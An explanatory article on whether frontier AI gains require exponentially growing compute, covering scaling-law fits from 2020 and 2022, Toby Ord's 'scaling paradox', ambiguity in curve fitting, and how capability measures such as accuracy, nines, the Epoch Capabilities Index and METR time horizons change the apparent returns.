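# Do frontier AI gains require exponentially growing compute, and is that a plateau?

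## The claim and the terms it uses

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models available at a given date. Since 2020 their developers have improved them largely by using more computation in training, and since late 2024 also by using more each time a model answers a question. Some analysts argue that each further step of improvement now requires a multiple of the computation needed for the one before, and that progress must therefore slow or stop.

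The computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a page of statistics from the research institute Epoch AI. The institute also publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for each model, estimated from its results on many tests. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models appeared. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the top score, 166 points, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October.

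Capability rises by a steady amount each year, while the compute used to achieve it multiplies. The two trends seem to conflict because one looks like healthy progress and the other like uncontrolled growth.

### Compute, and where developers spend it

Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. The similar abbreviation FLOPS usually means operations per second, which is a rate rather than a quantity. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares FLOP to a stock and FLOPS to a flow. A machine running at a quadrillion operations per second performs about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP in a day.

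Outsiders can rarely count a model's operations, so they estimate them. They usually multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens, then by six, as in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026). Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words that it processes. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens would need about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Doubling both the parameters and the tokens would quadruple the figure.

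In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University, puts the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-2 at 4 × 10^21 FLOP, GPT-3 at 3 × 10^23 and GPT-4 at 2 × 10^25. A computer performing a quadrillion operations per second would take more than 600 years to train GPT-4. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

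Developers use this compute in stages. The first and usually largest is pre-training, in which the model predicts the next word of a passage from the words before it, and the training procedure then adjusts the parameters to make the correct word slightly more likely. Repeating this a great many times produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but has not been trained specifically to follow instructions.

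In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the model attempts a task, such as a mathematics problem, and the training procedure rewards successful attempts so that similar ones become more likely. Much of the compute goes into producing the attempts. In one common method, the model generates a group of answers to each prompt, a reference copy of the model processes the same answers for comparison, and the procedure then updates the model's parameters. The FLOP estimate in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* adds up the compute for all three steps.

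Inference is the use of the finished model. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as the process in which an AI generates outputs from a given input, and defines "inference-time scaling" as adding computation during this process so that the system can solve harder problems. Reasoning models do this by writing a long chain of intermediate text before they answer. Every token takes compute to generate, so a chain ten times as long takes roughly ten times as much.

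In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that runs a podcast, Ord compared pre-training to sending an employee through school and university, and extra inference to giving the same employee more hours for each piece of work. A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over all later users, but someone has to pay for inference every time the model is used.

### Benchmarks and loss

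Judging whether a model has improved requires a measure of capability. The most common is a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. For example, AIME is a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, and a model's score is the percentage of problems it gets right. This score cannot exceed 100%, even if the model's underlying ability keeps improving.

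Training loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, and pre-training reduces it. Researchers normally check it on text that they kept out of the training data. Loss changes smoothly and applies to any text, but nobody can tell from a small drop in loss what new things a model will be able to do.

Loss is still used to compare models. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers compare their base models by perplexity, which expresses the same information as loss on another scale. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), welcomed the proposal but objected that perplexity covers only pre-training and so misses "at least half the picture".

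### How to read a logarithmic axis

Most charts in this debate plot a score against compute, with compute on a logarithmic axis. Each step to the right on that axis multiplies compute by the same amount, usually ten, rather than adding the same amount as on an ordinary axis. The table below uses invented numbers to show the effect. Its second and third columns would plot as a straight line on such a chart.

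| Steps along the axis | Compute (units) | Score | Extra compute for this step | Extra compute per point gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20% | – | – |
| 1 | 10 | 35% | 9 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 100 | 50% | 90 | 6 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 65% | 900 | 60 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 80% | 9,000 | 600 |

Each step adds 15 points, but a point in the last row takes a thousand times as much compute as a point in the second, which is easy to miss when looking only at the line. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), Ord contrasts such charts with those for Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip. Moore's law charts have a logarithmic vertical axis, so a straight line understates how quickly transistor counts grow. When the horizontal axis is logarithmic instead, the line understates the growth in the compute needed. When OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning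 model, in September 2024, it published two charts with logarithmic horizontal axes, one for training compute and one for inference compute, and left the numbers off both of those axes.

The table also shows why the two opening measurements are compatible. If compute grows fivefold a year, it grows tenfold in about 17 months. A developer moving along the line then gains 15 points every 17 months, or about ten and a half points a year, as long as compute keeps growing at that rate. The score therefore rises steadily over time while the compute needed for each additional point grows exponentially.

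### The argument in four premises

The case for expecting trouble runs as follows:

1. Equal gains in capability require compute to grow by a constant multiple.
2. Recent gains came mainly from more compute.
3. Better algorithms lower the cost of each level of capability but leave the shape of the curve unchanged.
4. Compute cannot keep multiplying at its present rate.

Ord and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, both assert the first premise, though they draw nearly opposite lessons from it. Altman wrote in *Three Observations* (2025) that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Ord points to the GPT series, where each clearly visible improvement took about 70 times as much compute as the last. He finds that halving the loss takes an even larger increase in compute, by a factor of a million. The premise can be tested by plotting scores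 against compute, but the result may depend on the choice of score, because ten points on one benchmark need not represent the same improvement as ten points on another.

Epoch AI states the second premise most plainly, summarizing what drives AI progress as a story "dominated by scale". The word "mainly" in the premise leaves room for other causes. In the Epoch estimates that Ord used in January 2025, compute grew fourfold a year, while better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three each year. Together these give a twelvefold yearly gain in "effective compute", with about 40% of it due to algorithms.

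Ord later made a narrower claim about reasoning models. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), he argued that most of their advantage came from writing longer chains of text at each use, and that RL training contributed much less when he held output length fixed. In Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt disputes the common inference that rising token counts show gains come from inference scaling, because a longer task takes more work whoever does it. He attributes a gain to inference scaling only if the AI's cost has risen as a fraction of what a human would cost for the same task, and he suspects that most progress in 2025 did not meet this definition. Settling this takes data on what it costs to run models on each task, as well as their scores.

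The third premise also comes from Ord. On the figures above, a year of algorithmic progress divides every number in the table's compute column by three, but the next 15 points still take ten times as much compute as the last 15. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) offers two replies. The first is that the price of reaching a fixed level of capability falls by very roughly five to ten times a year, so an expensive result does not stay expensive for long. This is consistent with the premise but makes it less alarming. The second contradicts the premise: a better RL algorithm can steepen the curve, so that the same multiple of compute produces a larger gain.

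The fourth premise concerns money, chips and power. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), a forum debate that Toby Tremlett opened on Ord's essays, Ord argues that gains which depend on exponentially growing inputs "can't continue forever". Epoch's figures suggest that chip supply might become a constraint. The computing power of all AI chips sold in a quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, slower than the fivefold growth in the compute of frontier training runs. OpenAI and Anthropic have expanded faster than the world's total stock of AI compute, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* warns that the top developers may hold a much larger share of that total within a few years. Their growth would then depend more directly on how fast the industry makes chips. Yearly capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion. OpenAI alone committed to spending about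 $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

Epoch expects the growth in training compute to continue through 2030, according to its trends page. Altman sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop in the near future, because he believes the economic value of intelligence rises even faster than its cost.

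### Two different conclusions

People who accept the four premises draw different conclusions. Ord concludes that progress will slow, appreciably from 2027, but leaves open that a new method of scaling could replace the current ones. The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), extends the argument to AI systems that improve their successors. He finds diminishing returns at every step of that process, including when many agents work in parallel.

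The stronger conclusion is that progress has reached a plateau or soon will, meaning that capability stops rising even though compute and research effort keep growing. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reads Ord's first essay as an argument that progress will "hit a wall fairly quickly" unless AI speeds up its own research or a new kind of scaling appears. Constantin (2026), writing for the technology site The Next Web in *Stanford AI100 report*, says the 2026 report of AI100, Stanford's hundred-year study of the field, finds that scaling is hitting limits. "Hitting limits" could mean either conclusion, and much of the public debate is just as ambiguous.

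On the invented line in the table, fivefold yearly growth in compute yields about ten and a half points a year. If growth fell to 2.5-fold, the pace of the chip supply, the yield would be about six points, a marked slowdown but still progress. If compute stopped growing, a threefold yearly improvement in algorithms would still add about seven points a year. All four premises can therefore hold without a plateau. To conclude that there is one, the argument must add that either algorithmic progress also stops or the line itself flattens.

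## Logarithmic, power-law and saturating returns

The argument's first premise, that equal gains require compute to grow by a constant multiple, describes a logarithmic curve. Researchers have also fitted several other curves to the results of training runs. All of them show diminishing returns, but they differ greatly in how much compute the next gain requires.

### Three curves and the cost of the next gain

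On a logarithmic curve, a score S depends on compute C as follows, where a and b are constants estimated from data:

S = a + b log C

With logarithms to base 10, doubling compute adds about 0.3b to the score, whatever the starting point. A gain of g points takes 10^(g/b) times the compute, and the next g points take the same multiple again, so n such gains take 10^(ng/b) times the original compute. The invented table in the previous section follows this curve with b = 15 points.

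A power law usually describes loss, where lower is better:

L = k C^(−p)

If loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −p, doubling compute multiplies the loss by 2^(−p), so each doubling removes the same percentage of the loss rather than the same amount. Lowering the loss from L to L − d takes (L / (L − d))^(1/p) times the compute. This multiple rises as the loss falls, because the same d is a larger share of the remaining loss.

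The third kind of curve has a limit. One version adds a constant to the power law:

L = E + K C^(−q)

Here E is the irreducible loss, or floor, and L − E is the reducible loss. Doubling compute multiplies the reducible loss by 2^(−q) and leaves E unchanged. Lowering the loss from L to L − d takes ((L − E) / (L − E − d))^(1/q) times as much compute, and this multiple grows without bound as L − d approaches E.

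Another version is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve with a limit at both ends. A catalogue of rival formulas in *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) includes one for loss:

L = E + (L0 − E) / (1 + (C/C0)^c)

L0 is the starting loss, and C0 is the compute at which half of the reducible loss has been removed. Each doubling of compute multiplies the ratio of removed to remaining reducible loss by 2^c. Going from half removed to three quarters removed therefore takes 3^(1/c) times the compute, and removing all of the last quarter would take infinite compute. Far beyond C0, this formula behaves like a power law with a floor.

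Strictly, a linear gain takes exponentially more compute only when returns are logarithmic. Under a power law, how fast compute must grow depends on how the gain is measured. Reducing the loss by a fixed amount takes a larger multiple of compute each time, so compute grows faster than exponentially, while reducing it by a fixed percentage always takes the same multiple. If quality is measured as one divided by the loss, the compute needed grows as a fixed power of quality, which is eventually slower than exponential growth. When returns saturate, the compute needed becomes infinite at a finite score, which never happens with exponential growth.

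### The 2020 power law

The best-known power law comes from OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). The researchers trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. They measured loss in nats, a unit based on natural logarithms. At a loss of 3 nats, a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 5%, and at 2 nats, about 14%.

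Loss followed a power law in each of three resources when the other two were plentiful. The exponent was 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for tokens and 0.050 for compute. The compute figure assumes that the developer splits the budget optimally between a larger model and more training.

With an exponent of 0.05, increasing compute tenfold multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a reduction of about 11%. Doubling compute reduces the loss by about 3.4%. Halving the loss takes 2^20, or roughly a million, times the compute.

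This formula has no floor, so it predicts that loss will approach zero as compute grows. Kaplan and colleagues pointed out that this cannot happen, because natural language has entropy. A sentence can often continue in several ways, and even a perfect predictor cannot know which one the writer chose. Their data showed no sign of the curve levelling off. At larger scales, however, their equations contradicted each other, because the law for compute predicted a lower loss than the law for data allowed, given how few tokens their recommended training runs would use.

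The two predictions crossed at a loss of about 1.7 nats and a budget of about 10,000 petaflop-days, or just under 10^24 FLOP. Kaplan and colleagues expected their laws to fail at or before that point, although they warned that its position could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. GPT-4 used more than 20 times the compute at the crossing point, going by Ord's figure of 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Kaplan and colleagues therefore did not expect the 0.05 exponent, which they measured on the small models of 2020, to hold at the scale of today's frontier models.

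### The 2022 fit and its floor

At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. They fitted a formula with a floor and a separate term for each resource, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

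The constant 1.69 is the estimated entropy of the text. A perfect predictor with that loss would typically give the correct token a probability of about 18%. The second term is the penalty for limited model size, and the third is the penalty for limited training data.

The formula does not mention compute, but training compute is roughly 6ND, and this is enough to derive a compute exponent. Call the two exponents α and β. For a fixed budget C, replace D with C/(6N) and find the N that gives the lowest loss. At that point, α times the model term equals β times the data term. The two terms therefore keep a constant ratio as the budget grows, and must shrink at the same rate. Solving for N shows that the best model size grows as C^(β/(α+β)), and so both terms fall as

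C^(−αβ/(α+β))

With the published values, the exponent is 0.34 × 0.28 / 0.62, or about 0.15. Ten times the compute then cuts the reducible loss by about 30%, and halving it takes roughly 90 times the compute. This is far less than the factor of a million from 2020, but that factor was for halving the whole loss, not just the part above the floor.

The published values are known to be flawed. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from the colours in a published chart and repeated the fit. They found that rounding the exponents had made the predictions worse and that the original optimizer had stopped too early, which a lead author on the 2022 study later confirmed. Confidence intervals as narrow as the original ones would have required about 600,000 training runs.

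| | Published 2022 fit | 2024 re-estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Floor, E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Exponent for parameters, α | 0.34 | 0.348 |
| Exponent for tokens, β | 0.28 | 0.366 |
| Derived exponent for compute | 0.154 | 0.178 |
| Compute needed to halve the reducible loss | about 90 times | about 50 times |

Under the re-estimate, approaching the floor takes less compute, but the floor is also closer. Chinchilla, the model that the DeepMind team trained using its results, has a predicted loss about 0.23 nats above the floor with the unrounded 2022 values and about 0.16 nats above it with those of Besiroglu and colleagues.

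The next table compares the compute needed for equal drops in loss under the two historical fits and an invented logarithmic curve. The two studies used different text and split it into tokens differently, so only the pattern down each column matters.

| Drop in loss (nats) | Logarithmic curve (invented) | 2020 power law | 2022 fit with floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 4 | 100 times the compute | 87 times | 10 times |
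| 4 to 3 | 100 times | 315 times | 40 times |
| 3 to 2 | 100 times | 3,300 times | 12,000 times |
| 2 to 1 | 100 times | 1 million times | impossible |

The curve with a floor is the cheapest at first and the most expensive later.

The 2022 study also changed how developers divided their compute between model size and training data. The 2020 advice for a tenfold increase in compute was to make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times as many parameters and used about the same compute.

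Much of the disagreement came from experimental details. The 2020 runs all used the same learning-rate schedule, which controls how quickly training adjusts the parameters, and this made short runs look worse than they could have been. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) roughly reproduced the 2020 rule by copying the original batch size, schedule and method of counting parameters.

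The 2022 rule of about 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed amount of training compute. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that developers deliberately train many later models on far more tokens than this, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Those models are off the compute-optimal curve, so the derived exponent may not apply to them.

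### Ord's scaling paradox

In *The Scaling Paradox*, an essay for Forethought, Ord argues that the charts that persuaded the industry to scale up are evidence of very poor returns. He accepts that scaling worked, even though most researchers before 2020 expected progress to come from new architectures and few believed that scale alone could produce the whole range of abilities involved in thought.

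He begins with OpenAI's logarithmic charts for o1. When linear gains require exponentially more compute, computer scientists usually take this as a sign that the problem is intractable, at least with the method in use. This pattern is typical of brute force, in which a program tries every possible solution in turn.

Ord also points out that the original charts of the 2020 power laws have logarithmic axes, and that OpenAI cropped them so that each line runs from one corner to the other. Readers therefore have to judge the returns from the values on the axes, not from the visible slope. Compute rises from 10^−7 to 10^−1 petaflop-days, while the loss falls only from 6 to 3.

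Ord defines accuracy as one divided by the loss. An exponent of 0.05 then means that accuracy grows as the 20th root of compute, or equivalently that the compute needed grows as the 20th power of accuracy. The corresponding powers are about 11 for data and 13 for parameters. Computer scientists often treat a problem as tractable if the computation it needs grows as a fixed power of its size, but those powers rarely exceed 3. A 20th power fits this definition but grows too fast to be tractable in practice.

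Ord's last piece of evidence is the 2022 study. Its curve of loss against compute bends on a chart with two logarithmic axes, where a power law would be a straight line. He concludes that better quality requires even more compute than a power law predicts.

This is correct for the total loss. The formula with a floor has a slope of q(L − E)/L on such a chart. With the published 2022 values, the slope is about 0.10 at a loss of 5 nats, 0.07 at 3 nats and 0.02 at 2 nats. As the loss falls, the same percentage cut in total loss therefore takes a larger multiple of compute.

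A reducible loss that follows a perfect power law produces this bend once the floor is added, so the bend does not mean that models learn less efficiently as they grow. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) make the general point in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* that a power law with a floor is not a straight line on a log-log chart, and they warn that leaving out the floor can understate the exponent by more than a factor of two. In the 2022 formula, for example, the slope is 0.05, the exponent from 2020, at a loss of about 2.5 nats, although the exponent of the reducible part is three times as large.

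An earlier thought experiment by Kaplan and colleagues shows why the floor matters for Ord's measure. If someone adds random tokens to every test passage, every model's loss rises by the same constant, because no model can predict them. The models are as good as before, but their accuracy by Ord's definition has fallen, and doubling it takes more compute or becomes impossible. On the 2022 fit, a perfect predictor would be less than 15% more accurate than Chinchilla by that definition.

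If accuracy is instead defined as one divided by the reducible loss, the compute needed grows as about the 6.5th power of accuracy with the published 2022 values, and about the 5.6th with the re-estimate. Both powers are much lower than 20 but still well above the 3 or less that Ord regards as normal. His broader claim of steep diminishing returns still holds after the correction, but the bend does not show that the learning process is getting worse.

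The correction also has a weakness, because nobody has measured the entropy of text independently. Researchers estimate the floor from the same bend it is meant to explain. If the curve bent for another reason, such as poorly chosen training settings for the largest models, the fitted floor would include that effect too. Hoffmann and colleagues found that straight lines fitted to the first, middle and last thirds of their efficient runs had different slopes, and left the matter for future work.

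Ord resolves his paradox by arguing that AI has progressed impressively over time but not per unit of resources. He calls the scaling laws "a proof of poor but predictable scaling". The investment could still be justified despite poor scaling, because in 2020 developers had room to increase compute thousands of times over, and a system that could do much of the world's work would be worth an enormous sum. If revenue rises faster than technical quality, the financial return on compute could even increase as budgets grow. Ord also notes that humans become intelligent without reading an internet's worth of text. He takes this as evidence that some other learning method scales much better, and such a method could use the industry's existing huge data centres.

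### Why a limited range of data fits all three curves

Every smooth curve looks straight over a short range. In the invented example below, three curves pass through the same two points, at 1 and 10 units of compute. The third column is a power law with an exponent of 0.044, and the last column uses the floor and compute exponent of the 2022 fit.

| Compute (units) | Logarithmic | Power law | Power law with floor |
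|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 3.2 | 2.38 | 2.38 | 2.37 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 2.26 | 2.26 |
| 1,000 | 1.78 | 1.84 | 1.97 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.05 | 1.36 | 1.79 |

Between the two shared points, the curves never differ by much more than 0.01 nats, which is about the precision with which Besiroglu and colleagues could read losses from the 2022 chart. At a million units, the gap is more than 0.7 nats. Far enough to the right, the logarithmic curve predicts a negative loss, which is impossible, so it can approximate loss only over a limited range.

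More data points help less than one might expect, because a curve with a high floor and a steep exponent can fit the same points as one with a low floor and a shallow exponent. The 2022 fit and its re-estimate differ in much this way.

In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the 2022 formula in the standard way to four published sets of training runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data and runs from Meta's Llama 3. They then searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well, and compared predictions at up to 300 times the largest compute in each set. The compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. If compute grows fivefold a year, the predicted dates for reaching that loss differ by roughly one and a half to three years.

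Some of this spread arose because the standard procedure had not found the best possible fit, but better optimization does not remove the problem. On artificial data, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two fits within 1% of the best attainable error that still disagreed by a factor of 75. Their test also assumed that the formula was right, so doubt about which of the three curves applies adds further uncertainty.

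Predictions for real runs have the same weakness. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the 2022 formula describes its own data well when fitted to all of it. When the formula was fitted only to the smaller runs, its predictions for the larger ones became less accurate as the gap in compute widened.

*Saturating Scaling Laws for Equational Discovery* (2026) shows that short runs can fail to reveal a limit. In this toy experiment, programs discovered mathematical rules rather than predicting text. The short runs ended before the curve began to flatten, and the data were insufficient to determine the constant that governs the flattening. A plain power law gave better forecasts than a curve with a limit. But in all five runs that lasted at least 200 rounds, the curve with a limit fitted best.

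Researchers have tried to improve the formulas since 2022. *Skaling* (2026) combines features of the 2020 and 2022 versions. On one full set of runs, it cut the error in extrapolating to larger models by about two thirds, but barely changed the error on the most distant predictions. Barkeshli and colleagues would drop the two-variable formula of 2022 because it often fits poorly and has little theoretical support. They still find that a power law with a floor describes the effect of each resource separately, and that it usually fits much better than an exponential approach to the floor.

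Recent accounts also make more limited claims for any single exponent. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) restricts the power law to a middle range, after an early stage in which the model does little better than a fixed guess and before the loss levels off near its floor. A textbook treatment, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), calls the law "a local empirical model" because its slope changes from one setting to another.

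The choice of curve matters most for forecasts over several years. Suppose compute grows fivefold a year, starting from the first row of the last table. In the first year, all three curves predict a drop in loss of 0.17 or 0.18 nats. In the tenth, the logarithmic curve still predicts a drop of 0.17, the power law predicts 0.09 and the curve with a floor predicts 0.02. On the last curve, the yearly drop halves about every 2.8 years even though compute keeps growing fivefold a year. Whether such small reductions in loss would also mean small gains in capability depends on how one measures capability.

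## How the choice of capability measure changes the answer

The argument's first premise is about equal gains in capability. But whether two gains are equal depends on the scale, and the same test results can be expressed on many scales.

Suppose a developer trains five models, each with ten times the compute of the last, and each tenfold increase cuts wrong answers on a test by 60%. The table shows these invented results in four forms.

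| Compute (units) | Accuracy | Log-odds | Nines | Run of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 0.30 | 1 |
| 10 | 80% | 1.39 | 0.70 | 3 |
| 100 | 92% | 2.44 | 1.10 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 96.8% | 3.41 | 1.49 | 21 |
| 10,000 | 98.7% | 4.35 | 1.89 | 54 |

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the number of right answers per wrong answer. "Nines of reliability" count how many times the error rate has fallen by a factor of ten, so 90% accuracy is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. The last column is the number of questions in a row that the model would have a 50% chance of getting all right, if its errors were independent.

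The same five models can appear to show a plateau, steady progress or exponential growth, depending on how capability is measured. On a chart with a logarithmic compute axis, accuracy climbs steeply and then flattens just below 100%. The first tenfold increase in compute adds 30 points, and the fourth adds less than two. Log-odds curve slightly at the start and then rise in an almost straight line. The number of nines rises in a straight line, by 0.4 with each tenfold increase. The run of correct answers curves upwards, because it becomes about two and a half times as long with each increase.

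Relabelling each score with the logarithm of the compute that produced it straightens any rising curve. This keeps the models in the same order but changes the distances between them. Going from 80% to 92% took ten times the compute on every scale, but whether that step was smaller than the one before it or the same size depends entirely on the scale.

### Error rates and nines

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of measure can affect the answer. It compares a frontier developer, whose spending on compute grows exponentially, with a developer on a fixed budget, to examine whether the gap in their performance lasts. Better hardware and algorithms make effective compute grow exponentially for both, but it grows faster for the frontier developer.

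Fogelson and colleagues call a measure "meek" if the gap between the two developers eventually shrinks to zero, and "mighty" if it does not. Every measure with an upper limit is meek, because both developers end up close to the limit. A measure without a limit is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log C, where C is compute (they add a technical condition that rules out erratic growth). A measure that grows as log C has logarithmic returns but is still mighty, because the frontier developer's lead widens by the same amount every year.

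Accuracy is meek and nines are mighty, although both come from the same error rate. The derivation starts from the reducible loss L, the part of the loss above the floor. If an answer takes T tokens and the model gets each one right with probability e^(−L), it gets the whole answer right with probability e^(−LT). When errors are rare, the error rate ε is then roughly LT. Reducible loss falls as a power of compute, with exponent α, so the error rate does too:

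log(1/ε) ≈ α log C − constant

Halving the error rate takes 2^(1/α) times the compute, where α is the exponent of the power law relating error to compute. With the exponent from the 2022 fit, that is about 90 times. Each tenfold increase in compute adds less to accuracy than the one before, with the gain shrinking towards zero, but it adds a constant amount when accuracy is counted in nines (99% is two nines, 99.9% is three).

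A constant return can still be very small. With the same exponent, each tenfold increase in compute adds only about 0.15 nines, so going from 99% to 99.9% takes roughly three million times the compute. At fivefold growth a year, that is more than nine years of scaling. The derivation is idealized because it treats tokens as independent, whereas a model that reasons at length can correct its mistakes.

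Skill at games can be measured on the same two scales. Elo ratings, which are used in chess, are the logarithm of a quantity called Bradley-Terry strength. One player's chance of beating another is its share of their combined strength. In several board games, researchers found that Elo rises in proportion to the logarithm of training compute, so strength rises as a power of compute. The win rate against any fixed opponent, however, cannot exceed 100%. A cheap smartphone can already beat the world chess champion, so more compute adds nothing to a program's win rate against humans, though it may still help against other programs.

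What the user needs can justify the choice of scale. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers with the same coding agent. One checks its work every few hours and wants fewer mistakes in each stretch, so further improvement adds little once the agent's success rate nears 100%. The other wants to hand over longer and longer tasks at a tolerable failure rate, so every further cut in errors helps. The first engineer therefore sees diminishing returns and the second does not, even though they use the same model.

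### What an ECI point means

The Epoch Capabilities Index draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Its method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

In this formula, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that measures how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from benchmark scores alone. It doesn't use compute or release dates, so the method doesn't force the index to rise steadily with either.

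In this formula, the log-odds of the score equal α(C − D). Each ECI point therefore adds α, the benchmark's slope, to the log-odds, and this amount differs between benchmarks. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, and about 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21. A gain of 14 points, the frontier's yearly pace, would lift a model from 50% to about 75% on WeirdML and to about 95% on ARC-AGI.

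The scale's zero and unit size are conventions. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the difference between them. The scale has no maximum, and a model at 150 is not 15% more capable than one at 130. Small differences mean little because the scores are uncertain. Epoch gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a score of 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. That interval covers more than five months of progress at the current pace.

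Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This even spacing depends on the formula. A different S-shaped curve could fit the scores about as well and rank the models in nearly the same order, but space them differently. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and chose the curve for simplicity, assuming that a score rises roughly in line with capability unless the test is much too easy or much too hard.

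The choice of benchmarks also affects the answer. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their set probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight. Combining benchmarks into a single number also hides differences in what models are good at. Several Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern.

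### What a time horizon measures

METR, a research organization that evaluates AI agents, measures capability in a more familiar unit, human working time. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and then runs AI models on the same tasks. For each model, METR fits a curve of the probability of success against the logarithm of the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a person two hours, though it may need far more or far less time itself.

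Minutes have a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one horizon is twice as long as another. But equal gains in minutes may not be equal gains in ability. Going from one hour to two is the same gain in minutes as going from ten hours to eleven, but about seven times as large a gain in doublings.

The ECI and METR's time horizon are close to the same measurement on different scales. Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores with the logarithm of METR's horizons and found that a straight line explained 85% of the variation. According to Epoch AI, about five ECI points corresponded to one doubling of the horizon when the index launched. At that rate, a gain of 14 points a year means the horizon doubles about every four months. The same progress can therefore appear as a straight line on an ECI chart and an exponential curve on a time-horizon chart. If ECI gains are logarithmic in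 compute, time horizons follow a power law in compute.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, offer a reason why the horizon should grow so much faster than ordinary scores. Suppose a task consists of many steps, the model gets each one right with probability p, and a single error ruins the task. The number of steps H that it can complete with success rate s is then

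H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps, and one with 99.9% accuracy has the same chance at about 693 steps. This improvement of less than one percentage point would hardly show on a test of single steps, but it makes the task the model can complete half the time ten times longer.

The formula assumes that step accuracy stays constant and that the model never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues tested long tasks directly by giving models a list of words, each with a number. At every turn the model had to look up a word and add its number to a running total, so it needed neither outside knowledge nor a plan. Most models were almost perfect on the first step, but among those that answered without intermediate reasoning, even the best, a 32-billion-parameter model, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Larger models lasted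 longer, and the benefit of size did not appear to shrink, although no model family had more than four sizes to compare.

In these experiments, step accuracy fell after models saw their own earlier mistakes. The researchers confirmed this by inserting wrong answers into the history. Models that reason in writing before they answer did not have this problem. GPT-5 with reasoning completed more than 2,100 steps in a single turn, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4.

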